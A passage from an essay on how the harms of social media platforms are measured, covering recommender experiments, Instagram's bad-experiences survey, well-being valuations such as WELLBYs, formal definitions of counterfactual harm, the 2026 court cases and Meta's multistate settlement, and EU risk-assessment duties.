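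They then ran the system with 1,534 people, whose choices updated the lists. They measured polarization as the average political position of the articles right-leaning readers clicked on minus the same average for left-leaning readers, which can be calculated only for a population. Compared with a shared list based only on clicks, separate lists with a large reward for engagement increased clicks on extreme articles from readers' own side by about 20%, mostly by drawing clicks away from centrist news. The pattern of clicks closely matched the simulation (correlation 0.97).

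That agreement is good evidence that the mechanism works in this setting. But participants chose one article on each of four topics, so the study measured what they read, not whether they became more extreme or hostile. The researchers tested personalisation and the engagement reward on people only in combination and at extreme settings, so their estimates of how much each contributes come entirely from the simulation.

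Other simulations use no data from real users. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users, each with an opinion between −1 and 1. Users move towards the average of the posts they see that are within 0.45 of their own opinion, and they ignore the rest. For example, a user at 0 who sees posts at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 ignores the last one and moves towards 0.3. Users can also unfollow accounts they disagree with and follow recommended ones instead.

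Zhao and colleagues use different indices for separation in the network and for the split in opinions across the whole population. When the system recommends posts that match a user's opinion, the network tends to separate before opinions split. When it recommends accounts that share the user's contacts, opinions more often split first. If real platforms behaved like the first case, a survey of opinions would tend to detect division only after the network had separated.

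However, users in this model never react against views they dislike, whereas people in the Twitter experiment became more polarised after seeing the other side's posts. A simulation of this kind can show that a few simple rules are enough to divide a population, but not that people follow those rules or how much of a real country's division the rules explain.

### When a lower score is not an improvement

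A platform could reduce arguments by hiding politics altogether, but its users would then know less about what their government was doing. If a party tried to stop some citizens from voting, users who learned of it would have good reason to disagree with the party more strongly and might well feel colder towards its supporters. Hiding the news from them would therefore improve scores on measures of both disagreement and feelings towards the party's supporters.

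Social media's effect on protest is also hard to measure or to classify as harm. A press report described the *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, who protested in France in 2018, as "a beast born entirely from Facebook". Budak and colleagues reply that France had a long history of street protest before Facebook existed, so it's unclear how much the platform added. Even if it added a great deal, calling the whole effect harm would require judging the protesters' complaints and methods. Kalra cites evidence that social media can increase participation in protests, especially among underrepresented people.

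The classifier that Piccardi and colleagues used depends on similar judgments. If a post accusing a party of corruption expressed dislike, distrust, a refusal to cooperate and a wish to avoid the party's supporters, it would count as hostile even if the accusation were true. Moving it down the feed might make readers warmer towards the party but leave them worse informed.

People will also disagree about whether the conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues found was persuasion or harm, and many will decide based on their own politics. A less partisan objection is that X's ranking influenced users' views without their knowing how it selected posts. That objection would apply equally to a shift to the left, and it doesn't depend on whether the country became more divided.

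## Can different harms be added into one yearly figure?

Suppose that in one year a platform gives one teenager an eating disorder, makes a thousand adults slightly angrier about politics and helps ten thousand people find friends. Anyone who wants a single figure for that year has to decide how many angry adults equal one eating disorder, and whether the friendships reduce the total. People have tried to produce such figures by counting incidents, by converting effects into units of health or well-being, and by asking users how much money they would want in return for leaving.

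### Counting bad experiences

Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, Instagram asked its users about 22 kinds of bad experience in a survey called BEEF, after the company's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Almost 240,000 people took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Each person answered questions about five of the experiences, chosen at random, according to slides by Instagram (2024) that became public in a court filing. The possible answers were "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" and "No". The middle option let people separately report older incidents that they might otherwise have reported as recent.

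Of all respondents, 51.6% had had at least one of the five experiences in the past week. Haidt and Rausch report that 28% of users aged 13 to 15 had witnessed bullying and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. Girls of that age were almost twice as likely as boys to have felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts (27.4% compared with 14.6%). More boys than girls said someone had bullied them (14.4% compared with 8.6%).

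Higher figures for the same age group also circulate. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to work on user well-being at Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021 that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week. Bejar (2023) later explained in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that this was a share of the users that age who had had some bad experience, not of all users that age. Since 54.1% of the age group had had at least one bad experience, about 13% of the whole group had received unwanted advances ($0.244 \times 0.541$).

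The 51.6% figure depends heavily on the number of questions. If all 22 experiences were equally common and unrelated to one another, a 51.6% chance of at least one "yes" in five questions would mean a 13.5% chance per question. About 96% of users would then say yes at least once if Instagram asked all 22. The true share would be lower because bad experiences probably cluster in the same people, but it would still be well above half.

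The 22 experiences also range widely in severity, from seeing somebody threaten self-harm to seeing too many advertisements or having the app crash. Instagram's researchers scored each experience by multiplying the share of people who had it by how often they had it, and too many advertisements ranked as the worst problem. Somebody who noticed this ten times in a week added ten times as much to the score as somebody who received one sexual advance from a stranger. The researchers also asked which emotions people had felt and for how long, but only about one experience per person, and a count of incidents leaves those answers out.

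Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, raised a more basic objection in a deposition, calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Memory is unreliable, and Instagram learned the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the questionnaire. But only the viewer knows whether a nude image was unwanted, so reviewing posts couldn't replace asking. Counting complaints would miss far more cases. Bejar told Zuckerberg that about 1% of people with a bad experience reported it. Haidt and Rausch note that Snapchat staff received around 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) a month in 2022 and thought these were probably a small fraction of the cases.

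Even a perfect count would not show how much harm Instagram added in a year compared with the same year without it. If a boy's classmates would otherwise have insulted him at school, Instagram changed only where it happened. The slides give a rough idea of how often this could apply. Of the people who had been bullied, 14.6% knew the bully offline, while only 2.1% of those who had received unwanted sexual advances knew the person responsible offline. Few of those advances would have happened at school, although the same strangers might have used another app.

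Instagram compared users who had product changes from the first half of 2021 with a group who didn't. Users with the changes were less likely to report seeing violent images and more likely to report worries about data privacy. The comparison measures the effect of six months of product changes, so it can't show how many of these experiences people would have had without Instagram.

Haidt and Rausch write that they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents worldwide suffer direct harms on the major platforms every year. By direct harms they mean events such as cyberbullying or contact with sexual predators, rather than gradual effects such as depression. The claim is easy to believe, since 13% of 10 million young teenagers is already 1.3 million in one week.

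A more exact yearly figure is harder to get from a weekly rate. If 130,000 of a million teenagers receive an unwanted advance each week, the number affected in a year depends on whether they are the same teenagers. It is 130,000 if the same ones are affected every week, and nearly a million if a random 13% are. Both cases total about 6.8 million person-weeks, but being harassed every week for a year is a different harm from receiving a single message.

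### Years of health and points of satisfaction

Health economists account for severity by giving each condition a weight. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, so a year at 80% of full health counts as 0.8. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of full health. To calculate DALYs, economists multiply the years people live with a condition by its weight, then add the years people lose by dying early. Suppose a platform causes 10,000 year-long cases of depression with a weight of 0.2, and 20 deaths of people who would each have lived another 60 years. The total is 3,200 DALYs ($10{,}000 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 60$).

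These units suit illness and death, but they are less useful for mild unhappiness and don't cover hostility between political opponents. Some economists therefore use life satisfaction, which British official surveys measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year is a WELLBY, or well-being year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written for British officials who assess policies, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

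According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the lower end of the range is roughly consistent with the value the government already placed on a QALY, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives the equivalent in 2024 prices as £15,920. The method hasn't changed. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance. She cited the 2021 version and announced no replacement.

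With this value, a small average effect becomes a very large sum. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and lowers their life satisfaction by 0.05 SD for a year, and that one SD is 2 points on the scale. Each user then loses 0.1 points, and

$$100\text{ million} \times 0.05 \times 2 \times \text{£}13{,}000 = \text{£}130\text{ billion}$$

| Average effect | Point-years lost | At £10,000 | At £13,000 | At £16,000 |
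|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD | 2 million | £20 billion | £26 billion | £32 billion |
| 0.05 SD | 10 million | £100 billion | £130 billion | £160 billion |
| 0.1 SD | 20 million | £200 billion | £260 billion | £320 billion |

The effect size matters much more than the price. All three effects are about as large as those in the deactivation experiments, some of which chance could explain. If a study estimates a harm of 0.02 SD with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.05, the yearly figure ranges from a benefit of £26 billion to a harm of £130 billion. Narrowing that range to £13 billion either side of the estimate would require about 615,000 people, split into two groups of about 307,000. The larger of the 2020 deactivation experiments had 17,802 participants.

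The calculation also depends on several unstated assumptions. Those experiments measured happiness, depression and anxiety over a few weeks, so we have to assume that life satisfaction changes in step with them and that the effect lasts all year. If it lasted only six weeks, the £130 billion would fall to £15 billion. The Treasury's single price also implies that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everybody. In its guidance, the Treasury is less confident in life-satisfaction estimates for marginal changes, such as extra trips to the cinema, than for changes such as losing a job. The effect of one app among several may well be closer to a marginal change.

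The £13,000 figure also doesn't apply straightforwardly to children, the group that causes most concern. Parkes points out that no equivalent measure existed for them, because researchers had no consistent way to assign a value to their well-being, and proposes a child version of the WELLBY.

Even when a harm has an obvious cause, its estimated cost depends on the method. The Treasury guidance describes a study for the water company Anglian Water of what sewage floods cost households. For a flood inside the home, the life-satisfaction method gave £145,220 per property, while asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk gave £101,500. For a flood outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200, so the first was more than twice the second.

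### An estimate with invented inputs

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon made a much-discussed attempt at a yearly figure for recommender systems in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They wrote it for effective altruists, who try to work out where time and money will do the most good, and argued that it would be worth working on recommender systems that served users' considered interests.

People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook, another billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix. Vendrov and Nixon took 2.4 billion hours a day as a rough total, which comes to 100 million years of use every year. They then assumed that this time was 1% worse than it would be with better-designed systems, which gave a loss of one million QALYs a year.

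The first input is based on usage data, although not all of those hours followed a recommendation. The 1% was a guess that Vendrov and Nixon considered conservative. They said the answer could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, which gives a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs. To reach the top of that range, every hour on these services would have to destroy a full hour's worth of healthy life, unless the damage also spread into the rest of people's lives. They thought such wider effects were likely but left them out of the calculation.

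In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their post agreeing with a commenter that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". The note referred to their opening claims about addiction, damaged relationships and radicalisation, and said their main argument didn't depend much on them. But the weakness of that evidence leaves little support for the 1% figure. Later experiments have improved the evidence somewhat, but most compare using a platform with leaving it, whereas Vendrov and Nixon were comparing an existing feed with a better one that nobody had built.

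### What people would accept to leave

Money avoids the need for a well-being scale, because users do the weighing themselves. If somebody wants \$31 to give up Facebook for a month, then by her own reckoning Facebook is worth about \$31 a month to her. That was the median for users with advertisements in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. Multiplied by 12 months and 100 million users, it gives a benefit of about \$37 billion a year. (A proper total would use the mean, which a few very high demands can raise a long way above the median.)

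The same platform could therefore show a large benefit in money and a large loss in life satisfaction, and both calculations could be correct. One reason is that habit raises the price people ask to give up the platform. Allcott and colleagues try to correct for this in their estimate that overuse costs \$20.3 billion a year.

A sum of prices also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a man who harasses a woman on a platform would want £30 a month to quit, while she would want £20 because her friends are there. Adding their prices gives a benefit of £50. But she might pay £100 a month to have him gone. If so, the two of them together would be £70 better off without his account. The sum misses this because nobody asked her what she would pay for him to leave. The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok show how much the answer can depend on the question.

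HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for assessing spending and regulation, lists both problems among the reasons market prices can mismeasure social value. A price is too low or too high when a product affects third parties or is worse for its consumers than they realise. Prices also depend on income. The manual lets officials correct for this with weights that assume an extra pound is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. At the standard setting, a pound counts about two and a half times as much for a household on half the median income as for one on the median.

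### Whether benefits cancel harms

All these figures compare people's lives with what they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned that comparison into a formal definition which keeps gains and losses apart. Let $U$ be a person's welfare after some action and $U_0$ the same person's welfare under a default, such as doing nothing. Then

$$\text{benefit} = E[\max(0,\, U - U_0)], \qquad \text{harm} = E[\max(0,\, U_0 - U)]$$

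where $E$ means the average over people and chance. The average effect of the action is the benefit minus the harm.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either, so comparing survival rates doesn't distinguish them. But Treatment 1 kills nobody, while Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it (10% of all patients). The researchers say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

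A yearly total of net harm doesn't show how many people a feed harmed. Suppose an experiment finds depression in 12% of users and in 10% of people without the feed. In a million users, that is 20,000 extra cases. The feed may have made 20,000 people depressed and protected nobody, or it may have made 120,000 depressed and protected 100,000 others. The net total would be the same in both cases, and the data can't distinguish them because no experiment shows what would have happened to each person otherwise.

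Whether the 100,000 should count in the platform's favour is a moral question. Richens and colleagues represent the answer with a number, $\lambda$, which they call harm aversion. A unit of harm to one person is cancelled by one unit of benefit to another when $\lambda = 0$, and by two units when $\lambda = 1$. A platform that produces 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm scores 40 in the first case and −20 in the second.

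Haidt and Rausch are close to the far end of this scale. They argue that the benefits many users report don't matter when judging whether a product is safe for children, just as it wouldn't matter that many teenagers enjoy alcohol. That is right for deciding whether a danger exists, but less convincing for deciding what to do about it. In their own survey of American parents, 62% wished TikTok had never been invented. Only 9% wished the same of bicycles, which injure many children, presumably because parents also considered the benefits of bicycles.

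### Which alternative, and whose harm

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, and this default can change the result. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to it in *Quantifying Harm*. A doctor who had both drugs available can't excuse a death by pointing out that the patient would also have died without either. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20% of patients who die under Treatment 1, so on the paper's account Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%.

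Their definition adds a second standard, a default level of welfare $d$. If an action leaves somebody with welfare $u$ and an alternative would have left her with $u'$, the harm relative to that alternative is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\, u') - u\bigr)$$

provided that the action caused the difference. Say that $d$ is 6 on the life-satisfaction scale and a girl would score 8 without Instagram. If she scores 7 with it, she has lost a point, but Beckers and colleagues count no harm because she is still above the default. If she scores 5, they count a harm of 1, while Richens and colleagues' formula gives 3. This matches the ordinary idea that failing to make someone very happy isn't the same as hurting her. Somebody still has to say how satisfied a teenager is entitled to be. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an earlier paper that deals only with whether harm occurred, also requires a default.

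Even without that second standard, choosing a different alternative can reverse the sign of a yearly figure. In this invented example, 100 million users have an average life satisfaction of 7.0 with the current app.

| Alternative world | Life satisfaction there | Yearly harm of the present app |
|---|---|---|
| Each user loses the app alone | 6.9 | −£130 billion |
| Users switch to a similar app | 7.0 | £0 |
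| Nobody has the app | 7.1 | £130 billion |
| Everybody has a better version of it | 7.3 | £390 billion |

Each row answers a reasonable question. Someone deciding whether to delete their account needs the first row, a legislator considering a ban might need the second or third, and an engineer redesigning the feed needs the last.

The remaining choice is how to weigh a few severe cases against many mild ones. If a boy who dies at 15 loses 65 years at 7 points, and death counts as zero, the loss is 455 point-years. If 4,550 people each drop 0.1 points for a year, they lose the same total. So the £130 billion could represent 100 million people being 0.1 points less satisfied for a year, or about 22,000 dead teenagers. Few people would consider those equally bad, and a government would respond to them very differently.

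Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up expected harm can give inappropriate answers. This method treats one person's unit of harm as identical to another's. It ignores who suffers, so harm to 1,000 people picked by chance counts the same as harm to 1,000 people from one poor minority. It also doesn't distinguish certain harm to one person from a tiny risk spread over everyone. One proposed remedy weights each person's probability of harm to reflect how people react to risk. But people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them, so their behaviour doesn't supply a single set of weights. The philosopher Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls the concept of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it.

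### What a rough range can decide

Governments routinely make decisions with rough figures. The Green Book recommends testing how the result changes with each assumption and calculating switching values, the points at which a change in an assumption would change the decision. Suppose a rule that turns autoplay off by default would cost £2 billion a year in lost revenue and convenience, and the platform causes between £26 billion and £260 billion of harm a year. The rule is worth having if it removes at least about 8% of the harm at the low estimate, or about 0.8% at the high one. Officials can discuss whether an 8% reduction is plausible without agreeing on the total harm.

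This works for cheap measures when the evidence at least establishes the sign of the effect. It works much less well for a ban that would cost users £100 billion a year in lost benefits, because the decision then depends on where in the range the true value lies. It also does little to help check results afterwards. The autoplay rule has to raise life satisfaction by only 0.0008 SD to break even, and detecting a change that small would take over 26 million people in each group.

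Vendrov had "very low confidence" in the numbers he and Nixon used to rank the problem, but he calculated them anyway. The two hoped their essay would focus doubt on a few assumptions, as a mathematical proof can. That is a good reason to publish a calculation with its inputs. When people repeat the total without those inputs, a headline figure of £130 billion sounds like a measurement, and readers can't tell that halving one uncertain effect size would have made it £65 billion.

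A total can also become a target. In 2020, Bejar and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing bad experiences, which was sensible because the company acted mainly on numbers. But if the goal were to lower a rate-times-frequency score, the quickest way to meet it would probably be to show fewer advertisements and fix the crashes, without addressing sexual advances. A target in WELLBYs would have a similar weakness, because a company could raise its average by surveying people just after an enjoyable video or by losing its unhappiest users.

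The Green Book's own rules offer some protection against this. They require officials to describe important effects they can't express in money alongside those they can, and forbid choosing a project solely because it has the best ratio of benefits to costs. For a platform, that would mean listing sextortion, depression and political hostility on separate lines, each with its own range, and leaving some without a monetary value.

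## What do companies, courts and regulators measure in place of harm?

In December 2021 Instagram launched "Take a Break", an opt-in reminder that prompts users to pause for ten minutes once a session passes a set length. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, was assigned to find out how many teenagers used it. In August 2026 he told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted the features for limiting excessive use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165% had switched the reminder on and then taken the break.

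The team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. It didn't get approval because, Volichenko said, "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Ortutay (2026) explains in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that core metrics are Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. Volichenko said there was a lot of fear that the change would cause large declines in these metrics, which several levels of leadership would then have to explain to their superiors.

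By this account, the decline was a forecast, but everyone knew that if it happened, it would appear in the figures within days and be attributed to someone. Any sleep that teenagers gained would not have appeared there. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with one measured task suggests that a manager in that position will tend to put preventing the decline ahead of teenagers' sleep.

Instagram published a more flattering figure when it launched the Take a Break reminder. Adam Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. Internal documents put use among teenagers at 1.8%, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*. The figures can both be true because the first covers only teenagers who had turned the reminder on. If all these percentages described the same 1,000 teenagers,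 18 would have turned it on, at least 16 would have kept it on, and one or two would have taken a break.

Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled by waiting until September 2024 to make the reminder the default for teenagers. "Most teens didn't want it," he told the jury, according to The Jerusalem Post. Arturo Bejar, who also testified, compared the original version to an airbag that drivers have to turn on for every drive. Low uptake fits both explanations, because the log looks the same whether people dislike a feature or never open the settings menu. In the digital addiction experiment, most volunteers set limits on their own use when a survey walked them through it, which supports Bejar's explanation. Instagram could have tested this by turning the reminder on for a random half of its teenage users and counting how many turned it off.

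Mark Zuckerberg told jurors at the Los Angeles trial earlier in 2026 that Meta had once set objectives for screen time but had stopped pursuing it, according to Particle's *Zuckerberg Testifies in L.A. Trial*. That is compatible with Volichenko's account, because a company can stop setting targets for screen time and still reject a change that would reduce it. Volichenko was unhappy with Meta's priorities when leaving the company, and the Oakland trial ended before the jury could decide whom to believe.

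Bejar said that Meta has some of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts, but that it had "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking users it suspected of being under 13 (Fortune, 2026).

### How a court reaches a sum

A court can order a company to pay without knowing how much harm the company has done in total, because the court only has to decide whether the company harmed the plaintiff. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded \$6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M. No experiment could show how her life would have gone without the apps, so the jurors relied on her history and on witnesses who disagreed. They only had to find that her account was more likely than not to be true.

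Even for K.G.M., the \$6 million doesn't measure harm. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes that it combines compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for an injury, with punitive damages, which punish conduct. Two people with identical injuries could receive very different sums if one company had behaved worse. Multiplying \$6 million by the number of pending lawsuits wouldn't give a total either, since other plaintiffs may have weaker evidence or milder injuries. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies have appealed.

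New Mexico's case against Meta relied instead on consumer-protection law, which punishes companies for misleading or unfair conduct. A jury decided against Meta on 24 March, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, and set civil penalties of \$375 million. State law allows up to \$5,000 per violation, so the total corresponds to 75,000 violations at the maximum rate. Calculating such a penalty requires deciding what counts as one violation, but not proving how anxious each teenager became.

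New Mexico also argued that Meta had created a public nuisance. A judge decides this kind of claim and can order the defendant to pay for fixing the problem. The amount depends on what counsellors and school programmes cost. The privacy group EPIC reports that a judgment of nearly \$1 billion against Meta followed in August.

The total penalty can vary enormously depending on what counts as one violation. If the penalty is \$2,500 and 20 million teenagers use an app, counting one violation per teenager gives \$50 billion. Counting 50 visits by each teenager as separate violations gives \$2.5 trillion, although the teenagers and what happened to them are the same. The Next Web reported that the sums argued over in Oakland ran into the trillions.

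| Case in 2026 | What the sum depends on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, March | One plaintiff's injury, plus punishment | \$6 million |
| New Mexico verdict, March | Number of violations and the penalty for each | \$375 million |
| Settlement with the states, August | Negotiation, and what rival companies do | \$12.1 billion to \$17.1 billion |
| New Mexico privacy case, October | Penalty for misleading users about data privacy and hate speech | \$25 billion |

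The last row concerns a separate New Mexico case connected with the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). This one state's penalty, mostly about data, is larger than everything Meta might pay dozens of states over the treatment of teenagers. If these sums were estimates of harm, misleading New Mexicans about their data would have done more damage than all the alleged harm to young people across the country.

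### What a settlement price reflects

The Los Angeles cases are bellwethers, test cases that help both sides in thousands of similar lawsuits guess what a jury would do. Few have reached a jury. In a case due for trial in August, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and the plaintiff then dropped the claims against Meta. The next trial combined the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., against Meta and Snap. Jury selection began on 28 October, and Meta's settlement with K.D.B. became public two days later. HeadTopics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta* reports that Snap settled the following Monday, two days before opening statements.

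The terms of Meta's agreement are confidential, and even if they were public, they would mainly show what each side expected from a trial. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning \$6 million and a trial would cost each side \$0.5 million. On average, she would gain \$1.9 million from a trial ($0.4 \times 6 - 0.5$) and the company would lose \$2.9 million ($0.4 \times 6 + 0.5$), so any payment between those figures suits both. The Straits Times' *Meta settles, leaving Snap sole defendant in new social media trial* notes that settling also keeps executives off the witness stand. If the company believes their testimony would cost it another \$5 million in reputation, it should be willing to pay up to \$7.9 million, which is more than she could win, even though her injury is the same.

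### The settlement with the states

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day as "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

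Reports of the size of Meta's settlement differ partly because they count different things. The multistate group will receive between \$12.1 billion and \$17.1 billion. Meta gives a total of about \$18 billion, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reaches about the same figure by adding a separate agreement with Texas. By Meta's account, about \$5.3 billion of the total depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions and making matching payments. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) includes Snap along with those two companies.

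Under the payment schedule, California's maximum share is \$2,197,944,372.61, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The figure is exact to the cent because it comes from dividing up a negotiated total. For tax purposes, the states must classify at least half of the payments as restitution and remediation, but those terms don't mean that anyone has calculated what Meta owes for the damage.

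The changes to the apps are more relevant to measurement. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18.

- A two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, and teenagers need a parent's permission to turn it off.
- The apps block feeds and posting between midnight and 6 a.m. by default.
- Most notifications stay silent between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m.
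- Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- Teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that the recommender system doesn't personalise.
- The apps hide the number of likes and reactions by default.

Most of the terms last ten years. The first four items regulate minutes, clock times or interruptions. The states now use time to measure safety, after critics spent years objecting that platforms used it to measure success.

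Limiting time has practical advantages. Meta already records time for every account, so a limit needs no new questionnaire, and an auditor can check it against the log. Officials also don't have to decide which posts are harmful. The night block could plausibly reduce a specific harm, lost sleep, because a teenager who can't open Instagram at 2 a.m. has one less reason to be awake.

But minutes on one company's apps are still a proxy for harm. If five teenagers use Instagram for 30, 60, 90, 180 and 300 minutes a day, a two-hour daily limit doesn't affect the first three and cuts the total from 660 minutes to 420, a fall of 36%. If the other two spend the lost 240 minutes on TikTok, the group spends as much time on their phones as before, even though Meta has complied with the limit. Adults in the 2020 experiment did roughly this when they left Instagram. Meta argues in its announcement that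 teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another". The company has a commercial interest in seeing its rivals restricted, but that doesn't make the claim wrong.

Like a watch-time target, the limit treats all minutes alike, so it allows 110 minutes of videos about losing weight but not 130 minutes of guitar lessons. Direct messages don't count towards the limit and remain available at night, so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family. This exemption is sensible, but some of the worst experiences young users report, such as sexual advances and blackmail, can happen through messages. To address unwanted contact, the settlement separately restricts which adults can find and reach teenagers.

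The two-hour limit on Instagram owes a good deal to bargaining. If YouTube and TikTok accept equivalent rules, including a one-hour limit, Meta must tighten its own daily limit and extend the night block. A second hour on Instagram is no safer for a teenager's health when TikTok has no such limit, although a stricter rule may achieve more when teenagers can't switch to another app.

### Errors in guessing a user's age

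The limits apply only to users whom Meta identifies as teenagers. Within a year, the company must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart and meet set accuracy thresholds. Unlike anxiety, age has a true value, so an auditor can check the software's estimates against documents for a sample of people and calculate the error rate.

Software that identifies teenagers' accounts can miss teenagers or mistake adults for teenagers, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose there are 20 million teenage accounts and 200 million adult ones. If the software misses 10% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 18 million teenagers and 10 million adults. If engineers then adjust it so that it misses only 5% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 10% of the adults, it restricts 19 million teenagers and 20 million adults, so more than half of the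 restricted accounts belong to adults.

David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026) that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta can wrongly class as minors. A company penalized only for classing minors as adults has a reason to class more adults as minors. Greene also objects that everyone, including adults, will have to go through age estimation. Teenagers can escape some restrictions only through their parents, who in return learn a great deal about whom their children talk to and how they use the apps. That could seriously harm a teenager whose parents are hostile to the friends or information she finds online, and counting minutes would not detect the harm.

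The Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil-liberties group, welcomes the additional controls for families but sees significant risks to privacy and free expression. It told Fortune (2026) that the settlement would limit all children's access "regardless of their individual needs". An improvement in the average could hide the harm to teenagers whom the limit cuts off from their main source of support. Parents can lift the limit, but this helps only teenagers who are willing to ask and whose parents agree.

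### Checking compliance is easier than checking benefit

An independent auditor will assess Meta's compliance for five years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most of the terms last twice that long. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together, and the auditor has access to raw data, internal documents and staff. If the audit finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but otherwise Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

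Such an audit can establish whether the night block works at midnight and how many teenagers get round it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers raised a similar concern when she asked about back doors in the parental controls before approving the deal. To find out whether the limits help teenagers sleep better or feel less depressed, researchers would need a comparison group, which is hard to find because the default settings reach all teenagers in the participating states at about the same time. The states could have phased in the limits at randomly chosen schools, much as colleges got Facebook at different times, but they would have had to withhold protections they believed in from some children.

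The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), which asked the judge to approve the deal, says that the relief "directly addresses the violations alleged". Addressing those violations is the right test for a lawsuit, but Meta could meet it without any change in the rate of depression. Meta also promises to evaluate regularly how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. This comes closer to measuring harm, but the results will depend on which experiences Meta includes and how it words the questions, as they did in the 2021 bad-experiences survey.

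Outsiders may not be able to check the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who work on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Bejar warned parents and officials not to treat the settlement as an "all clear". Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it doesn't address infinite scroll. The settlement also provides for a research foundation that will receive data from users who consent, although they may differ from users who don't.

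### What Europe asks platforms to assess

Under Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, whether or not anyone has sued them. They must do this every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law groups the risks into illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and effects on such things as public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how likely and how severe each risk is, and how their recommender systems and other design choices influence it. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

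The duty is partly procedural, so the European Commission, which enforces it against the largest platforms, can act without knowing how many people a feature has harmed. In 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded users with points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok hadn't assessed the risks first, and within months the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

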